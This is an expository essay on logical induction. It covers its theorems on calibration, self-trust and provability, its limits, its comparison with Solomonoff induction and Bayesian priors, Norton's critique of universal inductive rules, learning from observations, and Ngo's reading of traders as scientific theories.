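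"Logical Induction" gives an example in which the proportion of true sentences doesn't settle. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, and those in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether one remote digit of pi is even. The sensible price is 50 cents throughout. But if the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the next block is false, the proportion falls to 10% or less. A good reasoner would therefore look badly calibrated most of the time. For such sequences, the general calibration theorem guarantees only that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning close to the average price, although a stronger version of the theorem about pi does give the price of 50 cents.

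Calibration is also easy to fake. If only 70 of a forecaster's 100 "80%" predictions came true, it could add 50 certainties, call them 80% likely too, and finish with 120 out of 150. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove something stronger. Where the proportions settle, no efficient method of selecting sentences, even one that uses the market's own prices, can find a group that the market prices too high or too low on average in the long run. The forecaster above would fail this test, because its certainties are a group priced too low.

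### Beliefs about its own beliefs

If the axioms can describe computations, a logical inductor can price claims about its own prices. One such claim is "today's price of sentence n is above 70 cents", with a new n each day. The claim's price approaches $1 on days when it is clearly true and zero on days when it is clearly false. A trader can read the day's prices, so if sentence n costs 75 cents and the claim costs only 60, the trader can buy the claim and wait for the judge to confirm the calculation. The trader's order must grow gradually as the price of sentence n rises above 70 cents, so the trader cannot correct errors when that price is extremely close to 70. This imprecision avoids the contradictions that sentences about their own prices would otherwise produce.

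Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that today's price comes to match the price the market expects on a later day. The market can express this expectation through the price of a bundle of claims. Suppose a bundle contains a tenth of a share in each of ten claims: that the price of X on day 200 will be above 0 cents, above 10 cents, and so on up to 90. If the price on day 200 is 63 cents, seven of the claims are true and the bundle pays 70 cents. With more claims, the payment would match the price more closely. Suppose the bundle costs 60 cents today and a share in X costs only 40. A trader can sell the bundle, buy the share and keep the 20-cent difference. On day 200, the trader sells the share for roughly what it owes on the bundle. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep expecting its prices to rise without raising them now.

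This is still weaker than trust. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives X a probability of 50% but is sure it will later give X a probability of 0% if X is true and 100% if X is false. Its expected later probability is 50%, the same as today's, but it has every reason to distrust its later self.

The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, conditional on its later price for X exceeding 95 cents, a logical inductor must give X a probability of at least 95%. Suppose it instead sold a bet on X for 70 cents, to be refunded unless the later price exceeds 95 cents. A trader would buy the bet and, if the price did rise that far, sell a share in X for more than 95 cents. The trader would then be more than 25 cents ahead whether X was true or false.

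The word "roughly" allows for an exception. Let X be the sentence "the price of X on day 200 will be below 95 cents". If that price is above 95 cents, X is false, so supposing such a price should make X almost certainly false. The theorem avoids this problem by letting the condition take effect gradually as the price rises above 95 cents. Systems of pure proof do worse. Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that it will never prove a contradiction.

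### Why no program can set a deadline

Each of these properties holds from some day onwards. Garrabrant and colleagues prove by contradiction that no computable rule can give a day by which the price of every provable sentence must be close to $1.

Suppose a program f took any sentence X and any margin, and returned a day after which the price of X stays within that margin of $1, provided X is provable. We could then find out whether X is provable by running two searches side by side:

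1. Go through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of X.
2. Go through the margins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and look for a day later than f(X, 1/b) on which the price of X is still at or below 1 − 1/b.

If X is provable, the first search succeeds, and the second never can because f is correct. If X is not provable, the first search never succeeds, but the second does, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. If the price approached $1, a trader could buy one bet against X for 50 cents, another for 25, another for 12.5, and so on, without ever spending more than $1 in total. Since the judge never accepts X, there is always a plausible world in which every one of these bets pays $1, so the trader would exploit the market.

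One of the two searches therefore always ends, so running both would determine whether any given sentence is provable. No program can do that for axioms that can describe computations, so f cannot exist.

The proof doesn't rule out deadlines for narrower classes of sentences, such as those with a known limit on the length of their proofs. But without a general deadline, provability induction is little help in judging a particular price. The day's sentence could cost 60 cents on day one million without contradicting it, and a long run of good prices doesn't show that no bad ones will follow.

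### True claims that never reach certainty

Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which can be checked one number at a time. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a good reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true universal claim like this should approach certainty about it. Logical inductors do not meet this demand. If the axioms prove the claim, its price goes to $1, but if the claim is true and unprovable, its price settles below $1.

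No algorithm could fix this without giving up something else. Will Sawin and Abram Demski found the conflict at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in July 2013, and MIRI published it in *New report* (2014). They considered any computable method that comes to believe every true universal claim and whose probabilities fit together in some plausible ways. They showed that such a method must, in the limit, give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true statements of a more complicated form, "for every x there is a y such that...".

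A sentence about its own price shows how the conflict arises. Let S be the sentence "for every whole number k, the price of S falls below 1/k dollars on infinitely many days". Suppose S is false. Then there is some k, say 100, and some day after which the price of S never falls below 1 cent. This is a true universal claim that can be checked one day at a time, so the reasoner becomes certain of it. The claim implies that S is false, so the price of S must go to zero, which contradicts the claim that it never falls below 1 cent after that day.

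So S is true. Its price repeatedly falls below every positive level, and if it converges, it converges to zero. The reasoner would then be certain that a true sentence is false, although true axioms could never refute it. Logical inductors avoid such unfounded certainty, but as a result they remain unsure of some true universal claims.

For example, "Peano arithmetic is consistent" means that no proof from its axioms, however long, ends in a contradiction. A limited version of this claim is that no proof of up to f(n) symbols does, where f is any computable function, however fast it grows. In a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, the price of the limited claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows. But the price of the unlimited claim converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it.

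A trader who is sure of the claim cannot correct this by buying it every day. Some logically possible worlds contain extra "non-standard" numbers beyond all the ordinary ones, and a counterexample could be among them. Such worlds stay plausible however many ordinary instances the judge accepts, and the trader's losses in them grow without limit. The price stops short of $1 because of the limits on what the judge can rule on, so more efficient traders would not close the gap.

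### What the theorems leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues started from a list of properties people had wanted in a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics. Efficiency is one that logical inductors lack. They compare logical inductors to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but which has inspired practical methods that combine many predictors. They suggest an experiment in which very fast traders bet on a narrow subject and a standard approximation method finds the prices. In 2016 they called the outcome an open empirical question.

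A logical inductor also can't direct its computation toward a particular question. It works through its list of traders in the same order whatever its user needs to know, whereas a mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture would work on questions that bear on it. Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to steer the algorithm. They speculate that a separate program could do so by using a partly trained logical inductor to predict which facts are likely to be related, and occasionally training it further.

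"Logical Induction" leaves open whether logical inductors have two other abilities. The first is reasoning about what would follow if a true mathematical statement were false, as a mathematician could sensibly do with Fermat's last theorem in 1993. A logical inductor's price for that theorem converges to $1, and the proved results guarantee nothing about what the market would infer from its falsehood. The second is counting old evidence in favour of a new theory, as scientists did when general relativity explained a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit. A logical inductor does get better at finding patterns in old data, but it finds its "theories" by trying every efficient trader in turn.

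These gaps matter for proposed uses of logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate. FairBot either finds the proof within its budget or doesn't. The survey presents logical induction as a way for such an agent to have a degree of confidence while it is still searching. But the agent has to choose on a particular day, and the theorems don't establish how reliable that day's price is.

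### Whether the market is only a picture

The criterion is defined in terms of traders, but a program could meet it without simulating any. Its prices are still provably those of some market in which every polynomial-time trader takes part with a limited budget. The proof adds one more trader, whose orders cancel everyone else's at the program's prices.

The two traders in the earlier worked example together ordered 3 − 4p shares, which gave a price of 75 cents. If we add a third trader who always sells 0.6 shares, the total order becomes 2.4 − 4p, and the price falls to 60 cents, where that order is zero. We could produce any price this way, so the argument needs a further condition to separate good prices from bad ones.

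The balancing trader has a limited budget and loses whatever the other traders gain. If some trader could exploit the prices, the balancing trader would eventually run out of money and the market could no longer maintain those prices. If no trader can exploit them, each trader's gains are limited, but infinitely many limited gains can still add up to an unlimited loss for the balancing trader. We must therefore also give the other traders starting stakes small enough to keep the total finite. Such stakes always exist, although a program may not be able to calculate them.

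The result shows that we can always describe a reasoner as a market, whether or not it works like one inside. This resembles the familiar result that we can describe anyone with suitably consistent preferences as maximising expected utility, even if they never calculate it. The market description doesn't help us find good prices, because we design the balancing trader from prices we already know.

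Some of these properties are available without a market. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a method due to Sam Eisenstat that starts from a prior over sentences and updates it by Bayes' rule. Its probabilities converge to a coherent limit, and nobody can manipulate them forever by choosing which proofs to show it. Demski had already published a different computable method with coherent limits in 2012. So convergence and coherence are not reasons to prefer a market. The stronger reasons to prefer logical induction are provability induction and the other theorems about timing, which Garrabrant and colleagues derive from the single requirement that no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

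## Whether the market does without a prior

The logical induction criterion doesn't include a prior, and a market can open with any prices and still meet it. Bayesians have good reasons to doubt that this frees a reasoner from having to justify its starting beliefs. One of the best comes from Solomonoff induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues used as a model for their own method.

### Every program as a hypothesis

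In Ray Solomonoff's theory, published in 1964, a reasoner sees a sequence of bits and has to predict the next one. Its hypotheses are all the programs that print bits on some fixed general-purpose computer. A program of L bits starts with weight 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program gets half as much. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.

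The reasoner discards a program as soon as it prints a wrong bit. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next. If the remaining programs have a total weight of 0.03, and those that print 1 next have a weight of 0.024, the probability is 80%. This is Bayes' rule with a prior that favours short programs. Nobody can run the method exactly, because no program can determine in general whether another will ever print its next bit.

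Suppose a program of L bits generates the sequence. Whenever the reasoner gives the correct next bit a probability below 50%, it then discards more than half of the surviving weight. That weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−L), because the true program always survives. So the reasoner can make at most L mistakes of this kind. If the true program has 1,000 bits, the reasoner makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long the sequence.

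This limit depends on the truth being among the hypotheses. Suppose an opponent reads each prediction and then picks whichever bit the reasoner thought less likely. The reasoner will be wrong every time, and no program on its list generates the sequence, because such a program would have to compute the reasoner's predictions. Even against this opponent, Solomonoff's method has a weaker guarantee that it predicts at least as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error.

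The problem arises much more easily with a short list of hypotheses. Suppose a reasoner wants to predict whether remote digits of pi are even, and considers only two hypotheses: that each digit has a 1/3 chance of being even, and that it has a 2/3 chance. As far as anyone can tell, half of the digits are even. Each even digit doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each odd digit halves them. If the digits behave like coin tosses, even digits will sooner or later outnumber odd ones by ten, and the reasoner will favour the second hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. Later it will be just as sure of the first. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the reasoner never discovers that both are wrong.

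### Why it is hard to avoid judging simplicity

Norton opposes the Bayesian view in *Why Not Bayes*, arguing that no rule of induction applies everywhere, but he admires how the Bayesian method handles conflicting evidence. In his example, an old earth best explains the fossil record, while a young earth best explains the earth's cool temperature, given Newton's law of cooling. Someone told to infer the best explanation doesn't know which to choose, but could calculate the answer if they had well-defined probabilities.

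The calculation needs a prior, and Bayesians can argue that every other method needs something similar. For example, if straight lines join every pair of points marked on a circle, they divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one, two, three, four and five points. The number doubles with each new point up to five, but six points give at most 31 regions. The doubling rule and the correct formula both fit the first five cases, as do infinitely many other rules. Anyone who predicts the sixth case from the first five must therefore have some other reason to prefer some of these rules, usually simplicity.

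Scientists rely on such judgements as little as they can, partly because people are bad at noticing how much special pleading a theory contains. For example, scientists give a theory more credit for predicting new results than for fitting old ones. But they can't avoid the judgements altogether, since deciding what an instrument's readings show already requires some theory. Solomonoff's method penalizes special pleading explicitly, by halving a program's weight for every extra bit.

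The circle example also shows that simplicity can mislead. And the length of a program depends on the computer, so someone could design one on which the rule that gives 31 is shorter than the doubling rule. Switching computers changes the error guarantee only by a constant, but with just five cases, that constant may determine the prediction.

Objective Bayesians hope to replace such choices with principles. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, asks how confident we should be that a 21-year-old called Cheesewright will get a cough in the next year, if 17% of a sample of 21-year-olds did. Someone free to choose any prior could give any answer. The seemingly neutral prior that treats every possible sequence of outcomes as equally likely prevents learning. After 100 black ravens, the sequence with another black raven is as probable as the sequence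 with a non-black one, so the next raven is still only 50% likely to be black. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's system does allow learning, but for Cheesewright it permits any answer from 17% to 50%.

Williamson proposes that we match our confidence to the frequency in the narrowest group for which we have good statistics, and that if the evidence leaves a range, we choose the value nearest 50%. For example, a sample of 100 might only show that the frequency lies between about 10% and 24%, in which case we should choose 24%. The width of the range depends on how serious a mistake would be, so two people with the same evidence may reasonably give different answers.

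Williamson defends Bayesian induction here but gives up the usual practice of updating a single prior. Suppose 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis get a cough. If Cheesewright, who is 21, has tuberculosis, matching the statistics gives a 97% probability that he gets a cough. It seems to give 17% both if he doesn't have tuberculosis and if we don't know whether he does. With a single prior, the probability when we don't know has to be an average of the other two, weighted by the probability that he has tuberculosis, so it can equal 17% only if that weight is zero.

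An orthodox Bayesian can answer that the figure for people without tuberculosis should be slightly below 17%, because those with the disease raise the average. Williamson accepts the arithmetic but objects that anyone could then change the original estimate by correctly pointing out that some unnamed risk factor does not apply to Cheesewright. He therefore lets each body of evidence determine its own set of probabilities. He admits that his rules don't settle how to infer a frequency from a sample or when other evidence is more relevant than the frequency.

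### Traders who need not know the truth

A program in Solomonoff's method has to predict every bit, and a single error eliminates it, but a trader can specialise. For example, a trader can profit from a difference in price between a sentence and its double negation without judging whether either is true. Several traders can also be right about different things at once, whereas at most one of the competing Bayesian hypotheses can be true.

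A logical inductor would not keep switching between the two wrong hypotheses about pi. Suppose its price for "this digit is even" were always near either 33 or 67 cents. A trader could buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one and gain about 17 cents a share on average. The market corrects the price because the mistake is easy to exploit, even if no trader knows what produces the digits.

The theorems also hold whatever order the traders come in, but somebody still has to decide which traders to admit. The note *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* describes the choice of polynomial time as rather arbitrary, but shows that it matters less than one might expect. Even traders that run in exponential time can't exploit a logical inductor's prices if we look only at the prices on certain widely spaced days. Admitting more powerful traders therefore mainly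 makes the market learn sooner.

### Any beliefs at all, for a while

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. Their example is a market that prices every sentence at zero on day 23. A trader makes only finitely many trades on those days, so the change has a limited effect on its winnings. The trader's later orders may depend on the altered prices, but another trader with the original prices written into its formula could place the same orders as before.

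The proof doesn't require the number of days to be small. We could replace the first billion days of prices with nonsense and still meet the criterion, so a reasoner that meets it can believe anything on any particular day.

Critics say much the same about Bayesians who let people choose their priors freely. Norton, in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, writes Bayes' rule as a comparison of two hypotheses:

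P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

If the evidence favours H₁ by 1,000 to 1, someone who started at 1,000,000 to 1 against H₁ still ends up at 1,000 to 1 against it. However much evidence has arrived, for any final odds there is a prior that leads to them.

A Bayesian can never correct a mistaken prior of zero, but the market recovers from this error. If a logical inductor wrongly prices a sentence at zero, traders can buy it and the price can rise. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their market's prices may suddenly imply certainty that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, but that the market always corrects such errors eventually.

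The algorithm's prices on any day depend on the list of traders and the weights the programmer gave them, so they are not arbitrary. A programmer who favors a conjecture can put traders who buy it near the front of the list, where they will affect its price long before better-informed traders join.

### Two markets that never agree

The effect of such choices can be permanent. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither prove nor refute it. A logical inductor over those axioms therefore settles on a price strictly between $0 and $1, but the criterion doesn't determine which one.

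Suppose one market prices the continuum hypothesis at 50 cents, or odds of 1 to 1. A second market multiplies those odds by nine, to 9 to 1, and so prices the hypothesis at 90 cents. It prices any other sentence by averaging two of the first market's conditional prices, with a weight of 90% on the price supposing the hypothesis is true and 10% on the price supposing it is false.

Every trade in the second market has a copy in the first. Here is the copy of a purchase of one share in the continuum hypothesis:

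| Trade | If the hypothesis is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Second market: buy 1 share at 90 cents | gains 10 cents | loses 90 cents |
| First market: buy 1.8 shares at 50 cents | gains 90 cents | loses 90 cents |

The copy wins or loses nine times as much as the original if the hypothesis is true, and the same amount if it is false. A trade in another sentence can also be copied, using one bet that counts only if the hypothesis is true and another, a ninth of the size, that counts only if it is false.

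If a trader could exploit the second market while risking at most $10, its copy would risk at most $90 in the first market and would also win without limit. But no trader can exploit the first market, so none can exploit the second, and both are logical inductors. The argument adapts the one Garrabrant and colleagues use for conditional prices, and it needs the same small adjustments for days when the first market's prices contradict one another.

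The judge will never rule on the continuum hypothesis, so nothing will bring the two prices together. Similarly, two Bayesians whose prior odds differ by a factor of nine will keep disagreeing by that factor if no relevant evidence ever arrives.

Two markets' prices can also keep differing on questions that the judge does settle. The note *the set of logical inductors is not convex* describes two logical inductors over Peano arithmetic and an endless list of sentences, one for each day. One market prices each day's sentence near 50 cents, while the other prices it near $1 if it is true and near zero if it is false. Their prices for each sentence converge after the judge settles it, but by then their prices for later sentences differ.

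### How far this amounts to a prior

The limiting prices of a logical inductor contain something very like Solomonoff's prior. If the language includes extra symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, each standing for a claim that the axioms don't constrain, then the limiting price of "b₁ is true, b₂ is false and b₃ is true" can serve as a probability for the bit string 101. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these prices give every bit string more than some fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it.

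"Logical Induction" proves a similar result for single sentences. If the axioms do not refute a sentence, and the shortest program that prints it has k bits, its limiting price is at least C × 2^(−k), where C is a positive number that is the same for every sentence. A trader can enforce this by dividing $1 among all sentences, with more set aside for those that short programs can print. A sentence with a 10-bit program gets about a tenth of a cent. If its price falls to a hundredth of that, the trader can buy 100 shares. If the market underpriced sentences by larger and larger factors, the trader's possible winnings would have no limit, which the criterion rules out. The prices therefore favor simpler sentences, even though this preference isn't written into the criterion. But C may be tiny, so the result puts little constraint on the price of any particular sentence.

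Logical inductors can be made to look as if they update a prior. The note *what are universal inductors again* describes a probability distribution over infinite bit strings that works for any set of axioms. We assign a bit to each sentence, condition on the bits for the theorems proved so far, and read off the probabilities of the other sentences. Solomonoff's prior could not be used this way for arithmetic, because the probability it gives to the first n axioms of Peano arithmetic falls towards zero as n grows, so the conditional probabilities may be badly behaved. A logical inductor's limiting price for those axioms together stays above a fixed positive level, however large n is.

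The resemblance to Bayesian updating is incomplete because the distribution itself keeps changing. Conditioning today's prices on tomorrow's theorems does not in general give tomorrow's prices, since the traders also have another day to calculate. Logical inductors also differ from priors in that the average of two may not be another one. In the two markets over Peano arithmetic that keep disagreeing, the average price of each day's sentence is near 75 cents if it is true and near 25 cents if it is false. A trader who buys when the average is near 75 cents and sells when it is near 25 cents gains about 25 cents every time.

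Whether the market has a prior depends on what the word means. The traders' weights are not probabilities that the traders are right, and Bayes' rule does not revise them, so in that sense the market has no prior. This is why the truth need not be among the hypotheses. But a prior is also the part of a reasoner's beliefs that did not come from evidence, and the list of traders plays that role. Anyone who needs an answer by a certain date has to defend the choice of list, much as a Bayesian has to defend a prior.

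### Norton's case against universal rules

Norton argues that every useful method of induction needs something from outside the method. Suppose a method measured how strongly evidence supports a claim using only the logical relations between claims. If we know only that someone is an Australian or a New Zealander, the two possibilities are logically alike, so each gets half of the support. But if we divide New Zealanders into North Islanders and South Islanders, there are three logically alike possibilities, and New Zealand's share rises to two thirds.

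Norton adds two reasonable demands, that the strengths of support approach fixed values as we divide the possibilities more finely, and that adding or removing one possibility hardly matters when there are very many. He proves that any method meeting all these conditions is useless, because its strengths of support all converge to the same value. A useful method must therefore rely on some outside judgement, such as which division to start with. Norton counts Solomonoff's weights as such a judgement, because using them means assuming a world in which simpler hypotheses deserve more trust.

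*Why Not Bayes* gives a more general argument. A rule of induction has to exclude some things that logic allows, since otherwise we could infer nothing new from it. It will therefore fail in some conceivable domains, and only the facts about a domain can justify using it there. Norton's example of an argument made without such facts is Peter van Inwagen's explanation of why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen argues that only one possible world is empty and infinitely many are not, so if we spread probability roughly evenly over them, the chance of there being nothing is zero. Norton thinks we know far too little to draw so strong a conclusion, and that nothing justifies spreading the probability evenly.

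Norton's theorem does not rule out logical induction, because the logical induction criterion does not determine the prices. Once a programmer has fixed the list of traders, the algorithm determines every price, but it uses more than logical relations. If we swapped the symbols b₁ and b₁₀₀₀ throughout the language, some early prices could change, although the axioms treat the two symbols alike. The list of traders is the outside judgement that Norton says a method must have.

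The more general argument limits what we can conclude from the guarantees. The guarantees hold whatever the judge accepts, provided that a program generates its verdicts and the verdicts don't contradict one another. They are this general because they only compare the market with efficient traders. Meta-induction, the policy of following whichever methods have predicted best so far, relies on the same kind of relative guarantee. To trust the price of a given sentence on a given day, we must also believe that efficient traders can find patterns in the sentence's subject and have had time to find them. Whether they can is a fact about the subject, as Norton's argument requires, and we cannot learn it from the criterion.

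## Whether the same market can learn about the physical world

Nearly all the examples so far have come from mathematics. To learn about the physical world, a market needs a way to take in observations. The judge can accept them as settled sentences, or the reasoner can leave them unsettled and condition its prices on them.

### A camera as the judge

The sentences in the logical induction algorithm don't have to be about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the algorithm needs only basic claims that can be true or false, a way to combine them with "and", "or" and "not", and a judge that announces facts about them over time. The basic claims could be about the bits of a webcam image. Let S(n) be the sentence "the nth bit from the camera is a 1". On day n the judge reads that bit and announces either S(n) or "not S(n)".

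Traders then profit by predicting the picture. Suppose the camera watches a machine that tosses a bent coin, and 70% of the tosses come up heads. If the market kept pricing the next day's heads at 60 cents, a trader could profit by buying every day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market's average error goes to zero when each bet settles before the trader has to place the next one. This guarantee is stronger than the general one on calibration, and it applies here because the verdicts arrive quickly.

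The same market can also hold sentences about arithmetic. Suppose a computer flashes a lamp in front of the camera on day n if the nth digit of pi is even. A trader that has detected the connection can compare the prices of "the lamp will flash on day 500" and "the 500th digit of pi is even", then buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one. It doesn't need to predict the digit, but it can lose money if the bulb fails. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest combining empirical and logical learning in this way but leave developing the idea to later work.

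### Data that no program could generate

The definition of a deductive process requires a program that generates the judge's whole list. Such a program exists for the theorems of Peano arithmetic. For a camera, the program would have to print everything the camera will ever see, and if it films coin tosses that are truly random, there is almost certainly no such program. We could never prove from a recording that no such program exists, because a program can contain any finite recording. The assumption that there is a program still matters, because the theorems about the market concern endless sequences.

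The algorithm would still run, since it needs each day's verdicts only on that day and can read them from the camera. But a trader, by definition, works from the date and the history of prices, and has no direct access to the judge's list. This matters little in mathematics, because a trader can run the judge's program itself to find out what the judge has accepted, if necessary with a delay. It can't do that with the weather, so it would learn yesterday's bit only through the prices, which may be slow to reflect it.

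One repair is to give the traders a list of everything the judge accepted up to the day before, and to call a trader efficient if its number of steps is bounded by a polynomial in the date plus the length of that list. The proof that no efficient trader exploits the market needs little change, because MarketMaker limits its losses in every world, whatever the camera records, and Budgeter already uses the judge's list. A program can no longer compute the prices without the observations, but we should expect that of a reasoner who has to look at the world. The repair still treats every observation as certain, so it doesn't help with a blurred image or a faulty sensor.

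### Conditioning on sentences that nobody will settle

The other method leaves the judge as it is and uses the extra symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, which the axioms don't constrain, to stand for the bits from the camera. The judge never rules on them. After seeing 1, 0 and 1, the reasoner forecasts the fourth bit with a conditional price:

price of "b₁ and not b₂ and b₃ and b₄" / price of "b₁ and not b₂ and b₃"

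If "A and B" costs 6 cents and B costs 8 cents, the forecast for A given B is 6/8, or 75%. Early prices can give absurd answers. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market that prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which would make A 1,200% likely given B, so they cap the result at 100%.

The main reason to expect good forecasts is the theorem that logical inductors dominate the universal semimeasure, which is the set of weights Solomonoff's method gives to strings of bits. This means that the limiting prices give every string more than a fixed fraction C of its weight in Solomonoff's method. A string's weight is the total for all programs whose output begins with that string. Some programs stop printing, so the weights of a string's two possible continuations can add up to less than the weight of the string, which is why the weights form only a semimeasure.

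Suppose C is 1/1,000, and a program with a weight of 1/1,000 generates the camera's bits. Then the limiting price of the bits seen so far always stays above one in a million. This price is the product of the forecasts for the successive bits, so it at least halves each time the forecast for the bit that arrives is 50% or lower. Because 20 halvings would take the price below one in a million, there can be at most 19 such forecasts, however long the camera runs. The domination is also strict, because for any factor we choose, some string's limiting price exceeds its weight in the semimeasure by more than that factor.

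No program can compute the limiting prices, though, and on any day the reasoner has only that day's prices. A different theorem shows that conditioning a logical inductor's daily prices on a fixed sentence gives the prices of a logical inductor that has the sentence among its axioms. A reasoner who observes a thousand bits and then stops therefore keeps all the guarantees. If the observations never stop, the theorem requires a polynomial-time program that writes them all out, which is an even stronger assumption than the computable judge. Conditioning doesn't avoid the problem of random data, so the repaired definition of a trader looks like the better foundation for a real camera.

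### Traders as scientific theories

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that assigning probabilities to statements that are simply true or false works only in simple, restricted domains. He proposed giving degrees of truth to models of the world instead, and criticised logical induction in passing because it prices statements. In 2026 he withdrew that criticism. The market sets its prices through traders, which are something like models, and a trader's wealth is something like a degree of truth. Ngo now regards logical induction as a major step towards a formal account of how science works.

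In some respects, scientific theories resemble traders more than they resemble Bayesian hypotheses. Theories can specialise, as traders can, and nobody faults the law of conservation of energy for not giving the half-life of tritium. Theories can also succeed together, as conservation of energy and natural selection have. An ideal Bayesian starts with every hypothesis, while scientists often struggle to find even one that explains the data. The market is closer to science in this respect because new traders keep joining it.

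Defenders of Solomonoff's method can reply that all this reflects human limitations. Perhaps the true hypothesis comes in separable pieces, and scientists work on one piece at a time because they can't handle the whole and are poor judges of simplicity. If so, the market should be judged by how closely it approximates Solomonoff's ideal. But this ideal assumes the truth is on the list of hypotheses, and scientists often have to rely on a theory they know is wrong somewhere.

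Ngo himself identifies four ways the market falls short as a model of science. They concern old evidence, traders that have no theory, how much credit improved versions of a theory deserve, and the difference between wealth and truth.

### Mercury's orbit

In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, which is about 43 seconds of arc per century. Physicists took this as strong support for the new theory, H, but under Bayes' rule it seems to provide none. They were already sure of the evidence, E, so P(E) and P(E | H) were both 1, and the rule reduces to P(H | E) = P(H). An ideal Bayesian would already have been considering general relativity in 1859 and would have raised its probability then.

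Solomonoff's method treats old and new evidence alike. It tests every program against the whole record, and the penalty for length discourages programs tailored to known facts. In the market, a trader who arrives in 1915 with general relativity earns almost nothing from explaining the known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, because shares in it already cost about $1 and pay $1. The trader has to wait for new bets, such as one on how far the sun bends starlight, which astronomers measured in 1919.

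Scientists give a theory some credit for fitting old facts, but not full credit, because its inventor may have designed it to fit them. We could try to rerun the market's history with the new trader present from the start, but its orders would change the prices, and the other traders respond to prices, so we would have to recompute every day since. The other traders would also need to know that the new trader was created later and might have been designed with knowledge of the outcomes. Dealers in financial markets have a milder version of this problem. A customer who wants to buy may know something they don't, so they set their selling price above their buying price.

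A logical inductor can make some use of old evidence without modification. One trader could search the record for a simple theory that fits it and then bet on that theory's next predictions. If this strategy had made money in the past, the trader could bet heavily on general relativity as soon as it found the theory, partly because the theory fits Mercury's orbit. But the search has to be efficient. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a strong solution would have to explain how to generate new scientific theories, which their brute-force search does not do.

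### The same theory, different bets

A scientific theory makes predictions, but there is no standard way to turn those predictions into bets. Some traders have no theory, such as the one that trades on price differences between a sentence and its double negation.

Traders who share a theory can also end up with very different amounts of money. Suppose two traders start with $100 each and correctly believe that each event in a series has a 60% chance, while the market price stays at 50 cents. The first stakes 20% of its money on each event, as the Kelly rule recommends, and the second stakes 60%. If 60 of the first 100 events happen, the first trader has about $749 and the second has about 2 cents. Because their beliefs were the same, this difference comes only from how much they staked.

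Ngo expects that in the long run the largest winnings will go to traders whose models contain insights the others lack. He would like a proof that nearly all the wealth ends up with traders who use a particular betting rule, perhaps Kelly's. Without such a proof, we can't judge a trader's theory by its wealth. Traders with no theory may still be useful, since people sensibly rely on habits and traditions when their best theories are poor.

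### Credit for an improved theory

When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and added an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. The amended theory kept nearly all the credibility that Newton's theory had earned. In a logical inductor, an amended theory might be a new trader, whose starting weight depends only on its place in the list. If it is trader number 1,000, its copy with a $1 budget starts with a weight of 2^(−1001), however successful the original theory was.

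Ngo suggests letting traders give money to one another or invest in one another, and letting existing traders influence which new ones join. Investment would let a trader build on another's ideas without having to reproduce them. He is unsure which of these changes would matter and which would only add detail. The guarantees hold without any of them, because every efficient version of a theory is already on the list and a trader can revise its own methods in light of its results. But letting new traders inherit credit from existing ones could make the market learn faster, which would help because the guarantees include no deadline.

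### Why wealth is not degree of truth

A trader's wealth can be a poor measure of how true its beliefs are. Suppose a trader with a mostly true theory divides $1 million among 1,000 slightly different versions of itself. Each version has only $1,000, although each is about as close to the truth as the original. Traders also need to disagree with the market to make money. A trader who is right about everything earns nothing if the prices are also right, while one with a single correct but unpopular opinion can make a fortune. We could add up the wealth of similar traders, but comparing the groups by wealth raises the same problem.

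Ngo asks what we want degrees of truth for. If they determine how much each theory influences our actions, theories will still compete, because we can only do one thing at a time. He therefore suggests measuring how much we trust a theory compared with habits and intuitions that involve no theory. Two good theories could both score highly on this measure, but it is no longer the same as wealth.

A trader can also make money with a false theory. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets move on circles that move on other circles, can match the observations as closely as we like if we add enough circles. A trader who used it could profit from predicting what the camera records, but the recordings would never settle whether the circles exist.

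Critics also object that the published algorithm's budgets don't reflect credibility that traders have earned, since the proof works for any order of traders and the algorithm never removes one for doing badly. This is largely right, although losses do reduce a trader's influence by using up the smaller budgets. After a loss of $10, only the copies with budgets of $11 or more remain, and together they have 1/1,024 of the original weight. A trader's weight never rises, even when it succeeds.

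### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

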